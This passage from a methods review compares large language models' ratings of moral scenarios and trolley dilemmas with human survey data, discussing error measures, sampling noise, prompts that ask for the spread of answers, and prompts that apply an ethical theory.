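People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team but the model did not, and the model judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. The researchers suspected that models have trouble when moral intuitions compete. They called their finding "just one anecdote" and made no strong claim from it.

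Matthew Grizzard and his colleagues later compared the same model and GPT-4o with the 940 people on the 60 situations described earlier. According to Ohio State University, they also found high correlations. But the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts more favorably than people did, and bad acts more harshly.

The models also gave few distinct scores. Across the 60 situations, one used only nine and the other 16, while the human ratings took 57 different values. That comparison is a little unfair, because averaging many people's ratings produces fractional values that a model answering in whole numbers can't give. Still, the models gave identical scores to situations that people judged to be very different.

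The item averages in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* have the same pattern. These are four of its original scenarios, before any rewording, on the scale from −4 to +4:

| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking his wife from leaving home or seeing others | −3.00 | −3.98 |
| Copying a classmate's answer sheet in a final exam | −2.24 | −3.80 |
| Driving an hour out of the way to take a friend to work | 3.14 | 3.78 |
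| Housing a sick sister's five children for a year | 3.40 | 3.89 |

GPT-4o-mini gets the order right, but it rates both cheating in an exam and imprisoning one's wife near the bottom of the scale, whereas people see cheating as clearly less bad.

Newer models have not removed the problem. When Dillion and colleagues returned to the question in 2026 with 72 of the old scenarios and their rewrites, correlations over the full set ran from .93 for GPT-3.5 to .97 for GPT-5. The squared errors put the models in a different order:

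| Model | r, originals | r, rewrites | Mean squared error, all | Its square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .89 | 1.92 | 1.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .97 | .94 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| GPT-5 | .98 | .95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | .97 | .95 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

GPT-5 has the highest correlation, but Qwen, a much smaller open model, comes closest in scale points.

Dillion and colleagues found no significant tendency for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 or Qwen to err in one direction. They suggest that newer models may therefore have less of the systematic error that Grizzard found. Their test can't establish this because it averages signed errors, which mostly cancel out if a model rates good acts too high and bad acts too low.

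The identity for squared error, however, implies that GPT-5's ratings must have had a different spread from people's, and given the earlier results they were probably too extreme. GPT-5's average rating was about right, so if the spreads had also matched, its squared error would have been 2s²(1 − 0.97), or 0.06s², where s is the shared spread. To produce the actual error of 1.00, s would have to be about 4, which on this scale means that every act is rated at one end or the other.

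### Human benchmark noise

Average human answers are estimates too, and a second sample from the same population would give slightly different averages. Human benchmark noise is the expected difference between two such samples, and it makes no sense to require a model's answers to be closer to the human averages than this.

To measure how much average human answers vary between groups of people, Dillion and colleagues split their participants at random into two halves, computed each scenario's average in both, and took the mean absolute difference. Over 1,000 random splits, this difference came to 0.23 scale points. All four models' errors were significantly greater than zero, but so was the difference between the two human halves in every split. The researchers conclude that a significant gap doesn't by itself show that a model is wrong in a way that matters.

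Noise in the human averages explains very little of the models' error here. Half-samples are noisier than the full sample, and the error in a full-sample average should be about half the difference between the halves, or 0.12 points. If such errors follow a bell curve, a model that gave the true population averages would have a mean squared error of about 0.02, compared with Qwen's 0.57.

The models look better when compared with individual people. Individual ratings of a scenario had an average standard deviation of about 1.35, so one randomly chosen person would predict the average rating with a squared error of about 1.35², or 1.8, and the average of k people would have an error of 1.8/k. GPT-3.5 is about as accurate as one person, GPT-5 is nearly as accurate as the average of two people, and Qwen is about as accurate as the average of three. That is useful to a researcher who wants a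 free way to try out a scenario, but it is much less accurate than a survey.

Sampling noise also inflates distances between distributions, because distances can't be negative and so the errors don't cancel out. If a population splits 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10% across five answers, two random samples of 100 people will have a total variation distance of about 0.11 on average. A model that scores 0.11 against one such sample matches it about as closely as a second sample would.

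### Differences between conditions

Psychologists usually care less about a single rating than about how much it changes when they change the story. To compare these changes in models and people, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight published experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70B in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*. They averaged the answers in each condition and correlated the models' averages with people's for seven of the experiments; the eighth had too few conditions.

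Agreement with human answers varied by task and model. GPT-4 scored .96 and Gemini Pro .82 on whether a deception was forbidden, permissible or obligatory. GPT-4 scored .92 on judgments about broken rules. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, three models scored between .82 and .86, and Gemini Pro scored .57. Gemini Pro scored only .44 in an experiment on hindsight.

Some of these figures are uncertain. The deception correlations are based on nine averages, and the 95% confidence interval for Gemini Pro runs from .34 to .96. In the hindsight experiment, only 28 of Gemini Pro's 100 responses were usable, so its low score may partly reflect trouble with the answer format. Also, a model's answers can correlate highly with people's without being close to them. Claude 2.1's correlation on the questionnaire was above .82, yet its answers differed significantly from people's on 11 of the 15 items.

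Where the models reproduced an effect, they tended to exaggerate it. In a classic experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman starts a profitable programme without caring about its side effect on the environment. 82% of people say he caused the side effect intentionally when it harms the environment, compared with 23% when it helps. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro answered "intentionally" every time in the harm story and never in the help story, so the difference between the stories was 100 percentage points for the models and 59 for people.

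The hindsight experiment tested whether people judge a risk more harshly after learning that it ended badly. Researchers often express such an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. The largest effect among people was 0.83, while the effects for GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. The models' effects were larger partly because their answers varied less, with an average standard deviation of 0.88 against 1.62 for people. Halving the standard deviation doubles d even if the models' averages match people's. A researcher who used the models' effects to plan a human study would recruit far too few participants.

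Models often exaggerate human preferences, but not always. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) measured how much each trait changes a character's chance of being spared by a self-driving car. Most GPT-4o models had a stronger preference than people for sparing the law-abiding (0.8 against 0.4) and for sparing humans over pets (0.9 against 0.6), but a weaker preference for sparing the young (0.2 against 0.5).

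Most measures also have no place for indecision, which people sometimes express when asked to trade one life against another. Fetzer (2026) reports in *Who gets the kidney?* that models deciding which patient should get the only available kidney weighed the patients' attributes very differently from people and did not express indecision as people do. If the answer format forces a choice, undecided people are recorded as having a preference, and the score cannot reflect this difference in indecision.

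### Why one result can count as success or failure

Dillion and colleagues (2023) and Grizzard's team both studied text-davinci-003, and their findings are compatible. The first study tested whether the model's ratings rise and fall with people's, while Grizzard's team tested whether the two sets of ratings are the same. A high correlation is easy to get when the scenarios have obvious villains and heroes. But with a large human sample, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant, so a test of equality is nearly impossible to pass.

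The best measure of closeness depends on how the simulated answers will be used. A researcher who wants to pick the ten worst acts from a list of 200 only needs the acts in the right order. A correlation of .95 across a wide range of acts is encouraging for that purpose, though less so if the 200 acts are all similar. Reporting how wrong people think an act is requires accurate ratings, and a typical error of one point on a nine-point scale is too large for most purposes.

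Defenders of correlation also argue that a straight-line correction can easily fix a stretched scale but can't fix a wrong order. If the model doubles every judgment, for example, the researcher can halve its ratings. In general, the best straight-line correction reduces the mean squared error to sₕ²(1 − r²), which is zero when r is 1.

This correction requires human ratings for some comparable scenarios, and it works only if the stretch is the same in the new ones. The stretch was not uniform in the self-driving car dilemmas, where halving the GPT-4o models' preferences would correct their preference for the law-abiding but further weaken their preference for the young, which is already too weak.

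The sounder practice is to set the largest acceptable error in scale points before the test, and to report the correlation, the mean absolute error and the noise in the human benchmark together. An error of one point may be fine for a first look at a scenario, but it is too large for a study of a 0.3-point effect unless the researcher can show that the model's errors are nearly the same in both conditions and cancel out.

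## Asking for one answer or for the spread of human answers

A researcher who wants to know how much people disagree about an act can ask a model for a single rating hundreds of times, or ask it once to estimate the spread of people's ratings. Asking for the spread has usually come closer to human data, by a margin that depends on the model and the exact request.

### Why repeated answers vary too little

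In repeated sampling, researchers count 500 runs of one prompt as 500 people, but the runs differ only because the software draws tokens at random. If the model gives "no" a probability of 1%, about five of the 500 runs will return "no", whether 1% or 40% of people would give that answer. Running the prompt 50,000 times would only give a more precise estimate of the model's 1%.

In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with text-davinci-003, using about 1,000 runs per study at temperature 1. In six of the studies, nearly all the runs gave the same answer to a key question, so the researchers couldn't do the analysis they had planned. They called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of opinion as if they had one right answer.

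One of the six studies used the trolley cases. In all 1,030 runs, the model's answer was that pushing the man off the footbridge was impermissible, while 17% of 6,842 people said it was permissible. The answers varied in the switch case, with pulling the lever judged permissible in 36% of runs. Adding random demographic details to the footbridge prompt did not change the answer in any of 982 runs.

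Nearly unanimous answers could still depend on the order of the options. When a questionnaire asked for political orientation, the model chose "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of runs. After the researchers reversed the order of the options, it chose "strongly liberal" in 99.3%. Three of the nine uniform answers they tested this way changed.

Post-training probably explains much of the narrowness in models' answers. Pretraining heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something people write, so the model learns to cover the whole range. In post-training, a model can get a high reward by always giving one well-liked answer. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages as minimizing KL divergence in opposite directions.

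Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add that the people who rate answers for post-training prefer familiar-sounding text. They examined 6,874 pairs of responses with equal ratings for correctness, and found that raters tended to call the more predictable response more helpful. Under a standard post-training method, this preference has the following effect:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

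α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is how firmly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If two answers are equally good, the quality factor cancels, leaving only the power γ, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. With γ = 3, a split of 80 to 20 becomes 64 to 1, so the minority answer falls to about 1.5%. The raters judged general helpfulness, not moral verdicts. On a moral question, they may also prefer one verdict, and the quality factor would then favour it as well.

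*The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured the narrowing by comparing Qwen3 14B's answers to 200 factual questions before and after post-training, with ten answers per question at temperature 1. The average number of clearly different answers per question fell from 9.26 to 3.58. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give answers that are too varied, depending on the dataset.

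Post-training can also improve simulation. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models with their post-trained versions on 20 datasets, including the Moral Machine. On their scale, 0 means a prediction is no better than giving every option an equal share, and 100 means a perfect match. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed, but the gain shrank as disagreement grew, and scores fell on the most divided questions. However, they read the original models' answers from token probabilities and asked the post-trained models to state percentages, so the comparison mixes the effects of training and method.

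Repeated runs are still useful for some purposes. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* ran its basic prompt ten times for each respondent and question and used the most common answer, which makes a prediction steadier. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that repeated sampling reproduced people's preferences between experimental conditions reasonably well but failed to reproduce the variability of their answers, particularly the unusually large or small amounts they said they would buy.

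### Prompts that ask for the spread

Dillion and colleagues compared repeated sampling with four ways of asking about the whole population. Suppose each prompt starts with a scenario and the words "Imagine that 700 adults in the United States rated this act from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral)." It could then continue as follows:

- Repeated sampling: "Answer as one of these adults, chosen at random. Reply with one whole number." The researcher sends this 500 times.
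- Stated proportions: "What share of them chose each of the nine ratings? Give nine numbers that add up to 1."
- Mean plus standard deviation: "Estimate the mean of their ratings." A separate request asks: "Estimate the standard deviation of their ratings."
- Expanded moments: "Estimate the mean, standard deviation, skewness and excess kurtosis of their ratings. Is there one peak or two? If two, where are they, and what share of people is near each?"

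Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of it lies far from the centre. Dillion and colleagues asked for the standard deviation in a separate prompt because that estimate worked better than the one from their longer prompt.

The blend averages the stated proportions with the shares implied by the mean and standard deviation, so it needs no new prompt. If the stated proportion of people who would choose −4 is 15% and the implied share is 7%, the blend gives 11%.

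### From two numbers to nine shares

Suppose the model estimates a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1.4. The method assumes that ratings follow a bell curve with that centre and width, cut off at −4 and 4 (a truncated normal distribution). It then divides the curve at the midpoints between adjacent ratings.

The rating −3, for example, gets the slice from −3.5 to −2.5. These edges lie (−3.5 + 2)/1.4 = −1.07 and (−2.5 + 2)/1.4 = −0.36 standard deviations from the centre. A bell curve has 14.20% of its area below the lower edge and 36.05% below the upper one, so the slice holds 21.85%. Cutting off the ends leaves 92.34% of the full curve, and 21.85/92.34 gives a share of 23.7%. The same steps give the other shares:

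| Rating | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share (%) | 7.1 | 23.7 | 30.2 | 23.7 | 11.4 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Dillion and colleagues drew 1,000 random values from the truncated curve and rounded them, which gives nearly the same shares with a little noise. Researchers should report how they treat the ends of the scale. If the software moved values below −4 up to −4 instead of discarding them, −4 would get a 14.2% share.

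The nine shares have a mean of −1.79 and a standard deviation of 1.26, which differ slightly from the model's original values because the cut removes far more from the left side of the curve than from the right. The difference is larger for acts that people place nearer the end of the scale. A researcher can correct it by adjusting the curve until the final shares match the model's original mean and standard deviation.

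A bell curve also can't represent a public split into two camps. If half of people choose −3 and half choose 3, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 3. The method then puts 16% of people at 0, which nobody chose, and only 10% at each of −3 and 3. Stated proportions and the question about peaks can both describe such a split.

### Which method came closest

Dillion and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini from July 2024, GPT-5 from August 2025, and Qwen3 32B on the 144 moral scenarios. Each cell gives the average total variation distance from human answers, then the earth mover's distance. Lower is better for both.

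| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.65 / 1.43 | 0.61 / 1.18 | 0.54 / 1.10 | 0.63 / 1.16 |
| Stated proportions | 0.47 / 1.61 | 0.38 / 1.13 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 1.92 |
| Mean plus standard deviation | 0.32 / 0.72 | 0.34 / 0.79 | 0.30 / 0.65 | 0.37 / 1.02 |
| Expanded moments | 0.46 / 0.82 | 0.46 / 1.00 | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.43 / 0.86 |
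| Blend | 0.35 / 1.03 | 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.39 / 1.15 |

GPT-3.5 did best with the mean and standard deviation. For GPT-4o-mini, the blend was slightly better on total variation distance, while the mean and standard deviation were slightly better on earth mover's distance. GPT-5 did equally well with stated proportions and the blend. Stronger models seem able to estimate nine proportions directly, while weaker ones seem to do better when they have only two numbers to estimate.

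Qwen often failed to produce nine usable shares. Even after a second attempt, its stated proportions covered only 81 of the 144 scenarios, compared with 132 for the mean and standard deviation and 142 for the expanded moments. Where one half of the blend was missing, the researchers used the other half alone, as they did for at least 57 of the 138 scenarios that Qwen's blend covers.

The missing answers also make the scores in Qwen's column hard to compare, because each method is scored on different scenarios. On the 73 scenarios where every method worked, only the expanded moments (0.91) beat repeated sampling (1.10) on earth mover's distance. The mean and standard deviation scored 1.14, the blend 1.35 and stated proportions 1.95.

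Giving each of the nine ratings an equal share provides a rough baseline for these numbers. If the nine shares worked out above were the real ones, this equal guess would have a total variation distance of 0.44 and an earth mover's distance of 1.87. Repeated sampling looks worse than the equal guess on total variation distance, but it is clearly better on earth mover's distance because its answers at least fall in the right region of the scale. Qwen's stated proportions look no better than the equal guess on earth mover's distance.

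The comparison on moral scenarios isn't entirely fair to repeated sampling. That prompt asked for the model's own rating of the act, while the others asked about human participants. Some of the improvement may therefore come from mentioning people at all. The ISSP survey provides a cleaner test, because there the repeated prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant. These are the distances for the 36 questions with fixed answer options, with all 32 countries pooled:

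| Method | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.52 / 0.85 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| Stated proportions | 0.13 / 0.28 | 0.24 / 0.50 |
| Mean plus standard deviation | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.30 / 0.47 |
| Expanded moments | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.35 / 0.53 |
| Blend | 0.17 / 0.27 | 0.25 / 0.44 |
| Persona prompts | not tested | 0.37 / 0.60 |

The advantage of asking for the spread is at least as large here, so it can't come only from mentioning people. With GPT-4.1, the blend had the lowest earth mover's distance in 21 of 32 countries, and stated proportions had the lowest in the other 11. With Llama, the blend had the lowest in 26. Even with the best method for each country, GPT-4.1's distance ranged from 0.32 in South Africa to 0.58 in Japan, and Llama's from 0.30 in India to 0.64 in Japan and France. These figures slightly overstate the fit a researcher could expect without human data,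 since they couldn't know which method would work best in a given country.

The blend is a sensible default in that situation. For any scenario, its distance from the human answers is at most the average of its two parts' distances, by either total variation or earth mover's distance. A very poor part still makes the blend less accurate, as with Qwen.

### What opinion surveys add

Asking for proportions predates the moral scenarios test. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) first told models a biased coin's chance of landing heads and asked for a flip. The probabilities the models gave to "H" and "T" were far from the stated chance. The models came much closer when they wrote out 30 flips in a row or gave the chance as a number. A model can therefore be told the right distribution and still fail to sample from it.

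The researchers then tested five models on political and social attitudes in the United States, attitudes in other countries, and interest in books. The proportions the models stated had average total variation distances from the true distributions of 0.226 for Claude 3 Opus to 0.291 for GPT-3.5. When the models wrote out 30 simulated answers instead, the distances were 0.278 to 0.328, although even 30 random draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115. Guessing equal proportions for every option scored 0.363, and the models' raw token probabilities did worse, at 0.455 to 0.550.

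Raising the temperature helps some models match the spread of human answers, although it never changes which answer is most likely. Rescaling GPT-4's token probabilities this way reduced the distance between its answers and the human ones from 0.550 to 0.273, close to the 0.229 for its stated proportions. The same rescaling reduced Llama 3 70B's distance only from 0.495 to 0.469.

Meister and colleagues also had crowdworkers guess the distributions for the American attitudes and the books. The crowdworkers' distance was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 and 0.259 for GPT-3.5. The researchers gave little weight to a small lead over people, since people are known to be poor at guessing what their political opponents think, and nobody would replace a survey with such guesses. For studies that need individual simulated answers, they recommend having the model state the proportions and drawing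 from them with an ordinary random number generator. They also recommend including a few real distributions for similar questions in the prompt when these exist, which improved the fit for every model except GPT-3.5.

Stated proportions are also biased, because they spread answers somewhat too evenly. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) measured how evenly answers were spread in six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (all answers are equally common), people averaged 0.75, token probabilities 0.32 and stated proportions 0.85. Stated proportions can therefore match a population well just because its opinion is evenly divided, even if the model knows little about that population. For example, OLMo 3.1 32B's stated proportions fitted Mongolia better than all but one of 66 countries and regions, although its prompt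 named no country and the model had seen almost no Mongolian text.

In three of the models, the answer with the highest token probability differed from the answer with the highest stated proportion on 37% of World Values Survey questions. Neither was clearly closer to people's most common answer, so the advantage of stated proportions is that they better match the shape of the human distribution. Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions so that the top answer is the one the model would give. Their mixture is about as even as human opinion (0.73), but it is further from human answers than stated proportions alone, with a total variation distance of 0.338 against 0.288. The mixture is therefore better suited to studying how a model will behave than to predicting human answers.

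### Whether models know when to be doubted

A simulation would be safer to use if the model could identify the scenarios it was likely to get wrong. Dillion and colleagues asked the three GPT models to rate each moral scenario, estimate the standard deviation of people's ratings, and report their confidence in their own rating on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Correlation across the 144 scenarios | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
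|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated and real human standard deviation | .32 | .35 | .53 |
| Confidence and real human standard deviation | −.22 | −.32 | −.44 |
| Confidence and error on the human average | −.21 | .20 | −.02 |

GPT-5 predicts moderately well which acts divide people. Its estimates of the standard deviation of human answers correlate at .53 with the real values, which leaves over 70% of the variation unexplained. It also exaggerates the differences between scenarios. When its estimate was one point higher, the real standard deviation was only about 0.28 points higher on average. Before relying on such estimates, a researcher should check whether using the same typical standard deviation for every scenario works just as well.

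GPT-5's reported confidence did not predict its error on the average rating, and GPT-4o-mini reported slightly higher confidence where its error was larger. But the confidence question was about the model's own moral rating, not a prediction of what people would say. High confidence that an act is wrong can reasonably coexist with uncertainty about how harshly the public would rate it, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models are miscalibrated when predicting human ratings.

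The ISSP test avoids that problem because the models reported confidence in their estimate of the human average. GPT-4.1's confidence was still almost unrelated to its error across 1,151 combinations of country and question (r = −.04). On the 36 worldwide averages, higher confidence went with larger errors (r = .35). Llama did better, as its errors tended to be smaller when its confidence was higher (r = −.22 and −.39, respectively).

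Confidence was more useful for judging GPT-5's stated proportions. On the moral scenarios, higher confidence went with a smaller total variation distance (−.39). The relation was reversed for GPT-3.5 (.28) and absent for GPT-4o-mini. A researcher can use a model's estimate of human spread to decide which scenarios to check with people first. But the researcher still has to measure the model's error against human answers, because a confidence score that works for one model may be misleading for another.

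## Prompts that tell the model to follow one ethical theory

A theory prompt tells a model to give the verdict that follows from an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or deontology, whereas most of the prompts compared so far asked what people think. Researchers use theory prompts to test how well models can apply the theories, and to see whether any theory brings a model's verdicts closer to the public's. Recent models follow these prompts fairly well, but there is little evidence that this improves their predictions of people's judgments.

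### From a label to a list of rules

The shortest theory prompt only names the theory. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which trained models to argue about moral dilemmas, used a system prompt that cast the model as a scholar of one of five theories and a user message that told it to resolve the dilemma "strictly through the framework of" that theory. A name alone doesn't specify which version of the theory to apply, such as one that judges single acts or one that judges general rules, and the version can change the verdict.

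Defining the theory in the prompt narrows how the model can interpret it. Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024), in *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, told a model that it was a utilitarian assistant and added: "You believe that optimal actions produce greatest good for the greatest number of people." They told a deontological assistant that it believed an action is right to the extent that it follows norms. Short definitions like this can be poor, since a Kantian who thinks a society's norms are unjust would not agree that following them is right.

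A list of rules is even more specific. For the trolley experiment in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a list of rules for deontology that included never harming innocent people. But rules can conflict, and a list without priorities doesn't specify which one the model should follow.

Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, dealt with this by writing the priority into the prompt, which they call an ethical policy. In one of their dilemmas, Monica has done most of the work on a research paper, and her friend Aisha, who fell ill, asks to be named as first author. They wrote each policy at three levels of detail. These are the versions that favour honesty, with the two longer ones paraphrased:

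- General: "Honesty is valued more than kindness."
- Intermediate: People should keep their professional integrity even when it conflicts with a wish to help someone.
- Specific: Monica should uphold her scientific integrity and follow the rules of publishing instead of being generous to a friend.

The specific version nearly states the answer, so a model can get it right by understanding the sentence, with almost no reasoning about ethics.

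Models can favor an ethical theory even when the prompt doesn't name one. When Madur had models label their own answers without any theory prompt, Gemini 3 Flash labeled about 59% of its answers utilitarian, while GPT-5.5 labeled 41% to 45% of its answers deontological. A utilitarian prompt may therefore change one model's verdicts much more than another's, so researchers need each model's answers without a theory prompt for comparison.

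### Whether the model applies the theory

A prompt that makes a model apply an ethical theory correctly may keep it from matching people's judgments, and vice versa. For example, a model that follows act utilitarianism should approve of the footbridge push, but only 17% of the people in Park and colleagues' data called it permissible.

Rao and colleagues tested whether models apply ethical policies correctly, using four dilemmas with 18 policies for each. They gave each combination to five OpenAI models six times, changing the order of the answer options each time, for a total of 432 answers per model. GPT-4 gave the answer the researchers considered correct 93% of the time, ChatGPT 68% and GPT-3 53%. GPT-3 mostly gave the same answer as it had without a policy. Models were less accurate with general policies than with specific ones, with accuracy falling from 96% to 88% for GPT-4 and from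 85% to 63% for text-davinci-002.

Five human annotators did worse than GPT-4. The best of them matched the answer key on 71% of the 72 combinations, and their majority vote matched it on 81%. Their lower scores may be due as much to the key as to the annotators, since the researchers wrote both the policies and the correct answers.

All 29 of GPT-4's errors came from one dilemma. Rajesh, a teacher in a small Indian town, eats meat, and he can rent a house near his school only if he hides this from his vegetarian neighbours. Under one policy, the model had to put compassion for the neighbours' beliefs above justice. GPT-4 still recommended taking the house, on the grounds that he could eat meat there and respect their beliefs too. Rao and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards Western values, which is plausible, but one dilemma isn't enough to distinguish a cultural bias from a quirk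 of the story.

*MoReBench* (2025) set a harder test, requiring models to work out what a named theory implies. Experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning about 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories, and weighted each criterion from −3 to +3. Another language model then checked the reasoning of 14 models against the criteria. The models' average scores, out of 100, included 65.9 for Kantian deontology, 64.8 for act utilitarianism, 58.0 for Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7 for contractarianism, which derives morality from what self-interested people would agree to.

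Scores varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On virtue ethics, Qwen3 235B scored 74.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9. Part of that gap may come from what was graded, because developers of closed models such as Gemini tend to release only summaries of the model's reasoning, and a summary can leave out points that would have earned credit.

Researchers who can't afford a panel of philosophers could use the simpler scoring scheme from *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026). A grading model gives each response 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things: using the theory's standard, applying it to the situation, and supporting the conclusion with it. The score is the total divided by six. Suppose a model with a Kantian prompt invokes duty (2 points), applies it vaguely (1) and then decides by counting lives (0). Its Kantian score is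 3/6, or 0.5. The grader also scores the same response for utilitarianism, which in this example would show that utilitarian reasoning supported the conclusion.

Checking only which theory a response mentions is a much weaker test of whether the model followed it. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) tested two small models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, on 495 moral quarrels from Reddit. When the prompt gave one theory all the weight, the models almost always named that theory. But a model can write "from a utilitarian perspective" and then argue from duty. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) left theory names out of its prompts, partly because a model might only match the word "utilitarian" with "maximize welfare".

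A model that applies a theory should also apply it the same way when the wording of the prompt changes. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) wrote three prompts for each theory and scenario that hinted at the theory without naming it. They then looked for contradictions in the answers of three small open models, and found them in 9 of 36 pairs of answers for deontology and 7 of 36 for utilitarianism. In the scenario about lying to a mother with dementia, 7 of the 9 deontological pairs conflicted.

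That last figure is weak evidence of incoherence. One prompt asked whether it was right to lie to the mother, and another whether it was right to tell her the truth. The prompts also stressed different duties, so a careful deontologist might have answered them differently too. A better test would reword the description of the theory and keep the question the same.

Existing benchmarks may not reliably test whether a model is following an ethical theory. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) examined 100 items from each theory-based part of the ETHICS benchmark. In the deontology part, 18% could be answered just by knowing what is physically impossible. The utilitarian items require choosing the more pleasant situation, though many utilitarians think well-being includes more than pleasure.

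An alternative is to ask people to apply the theory. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) had people judge scenarios from a deontological and a utilitarian viewpoint and compared their answers with the pooled judgments of four models. The alignment scores were 56 for deontology and 61 for utilitarianism, rising to 68 and 78 on the scenarios that people found totally moral or totally immoral. This comparison shows whether models and ordinary people understand a theory alike, though both could misunderstand it.

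When prompting isn't reliable enough, researchers can train a model to follow a theory. *MoralReason* (2025) rewarded a model for decisions and reasoning that fitted an assigned theory. On scenarios outside the training set, the model's alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology.

### Ten prompts and 27 trolley cases

Ding and colleagues ran the largest comparison of theory prompts with public opinion. They took 27 scenarios from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, a website where visitors vote on whether to pull the lever. The scenarios range from the standard switch case to one where saving people destroys the Mona Lisa. The researchers tested 14 models from six developers, including o3, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Each model answered every scenario under ten prompts, nine with a theory or value and one without, for a total of 3,780 answers.

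In the system prompt, the researchers told the model that it was an ethics expert and, in every condition except the default, which philosophy to follow. The model had to answer "Yes" to pull the lever or "No" to leave it, and then explain its answer. The researchers marked a conflict when the explanation contradicted the answer. They used KL divergence to measure how far the model's answers were from the website's votes, with lower values meaning a closer match.

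| Prompt | "Yes" answers | Conflicts between answer and explanation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% | 0.82 |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% | 0.73 |
| Altruism | 76% | 6% | 0.72 |
| Fairness and equality | 67% | 6% | 0.68 |
| No theory | 66% | 8% | 0.76 |
| Deontology | 63% | 14% | 0.77 |
| Egoism | 61% | 8% | 0.76 |
| Safety first | 44% | 7% | 0.75 |
| Obeying the law | 37% | 7% | 0.74 |
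| Family loyalty | 31% | 9% | 0.78 |

The prompts changed what the models decided. The share of "Yes" answers ranged from 31% to 82% across prompts, and the range was wider in some individual scenarios. Models chose to save a best friend over five strangers 81% of the time under the family loyalty prompt and 13% under the fairness prompt. Deontology produced the most conflicts. The researchers explain that models often cited the rule against harming innocent people and then pulled the lever anyway.

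Ding and colleagues conclude that fairness, altruism and virtue ethics form a "sweet zone" of decisive, coherent answers close to human opinion. The claim of closeness to human opinion is weakly supported, because all ten divergences lie between 0.68 and 0.82, and none is low enough to show good agreement.

The paper doesn't spell out how it calculated the divergence. If each verdict counts as a distribution with everything on one answer, the divergence for a scenario is −ln(s), where s is the share of voters who gave the same answer. The paper prints vote shares for 22 of the 27 scenarios, and simple strategies would get these average scores on them:

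| Strategy | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Always side with the majority | 0.40 |
| Always pull the lever | 0.57 |
| Flip a coin | 0.80 |

On this reading, all the theory prompts are closer to a coin flip than to the majority, and a program that always printed "Yes" would beat them. The agreement figures suggest the same. Without a theory in the prompt, the best models matched the majority in 16 of 27 scenarios (59%). A coin would do at least that well more than one time in five, and testing 14 models made a lucky result more likely. Always pulling the lever would match the majority in 16 of the 22 scenarios with printed votes.

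The design adds further uncertainty because each model answered each scenario only once per prompt, so a chance variation in one answer can't be distinguished from an effect of the theory. The question also had one main wording, and wording can change how utilitarian a model appears. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) found that GPT-4o seemed less utilitarian than a reasoning model when asked "Should I...?", because that wording triggered refusals. When he reworded the prompts, for example to ask whether the act was morally permissible, all four OpenAI models he tested converged on utilitarian answers.

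Ding and colleagues changed the form of the prompt along with the theory. The utilitarian prompt was a one-sentence slogan, while the prompts for virtue ethics and deontology gave several rules. The extra conflicts under deontology could therefore come from the theory or from giving the model more rules to contradict.

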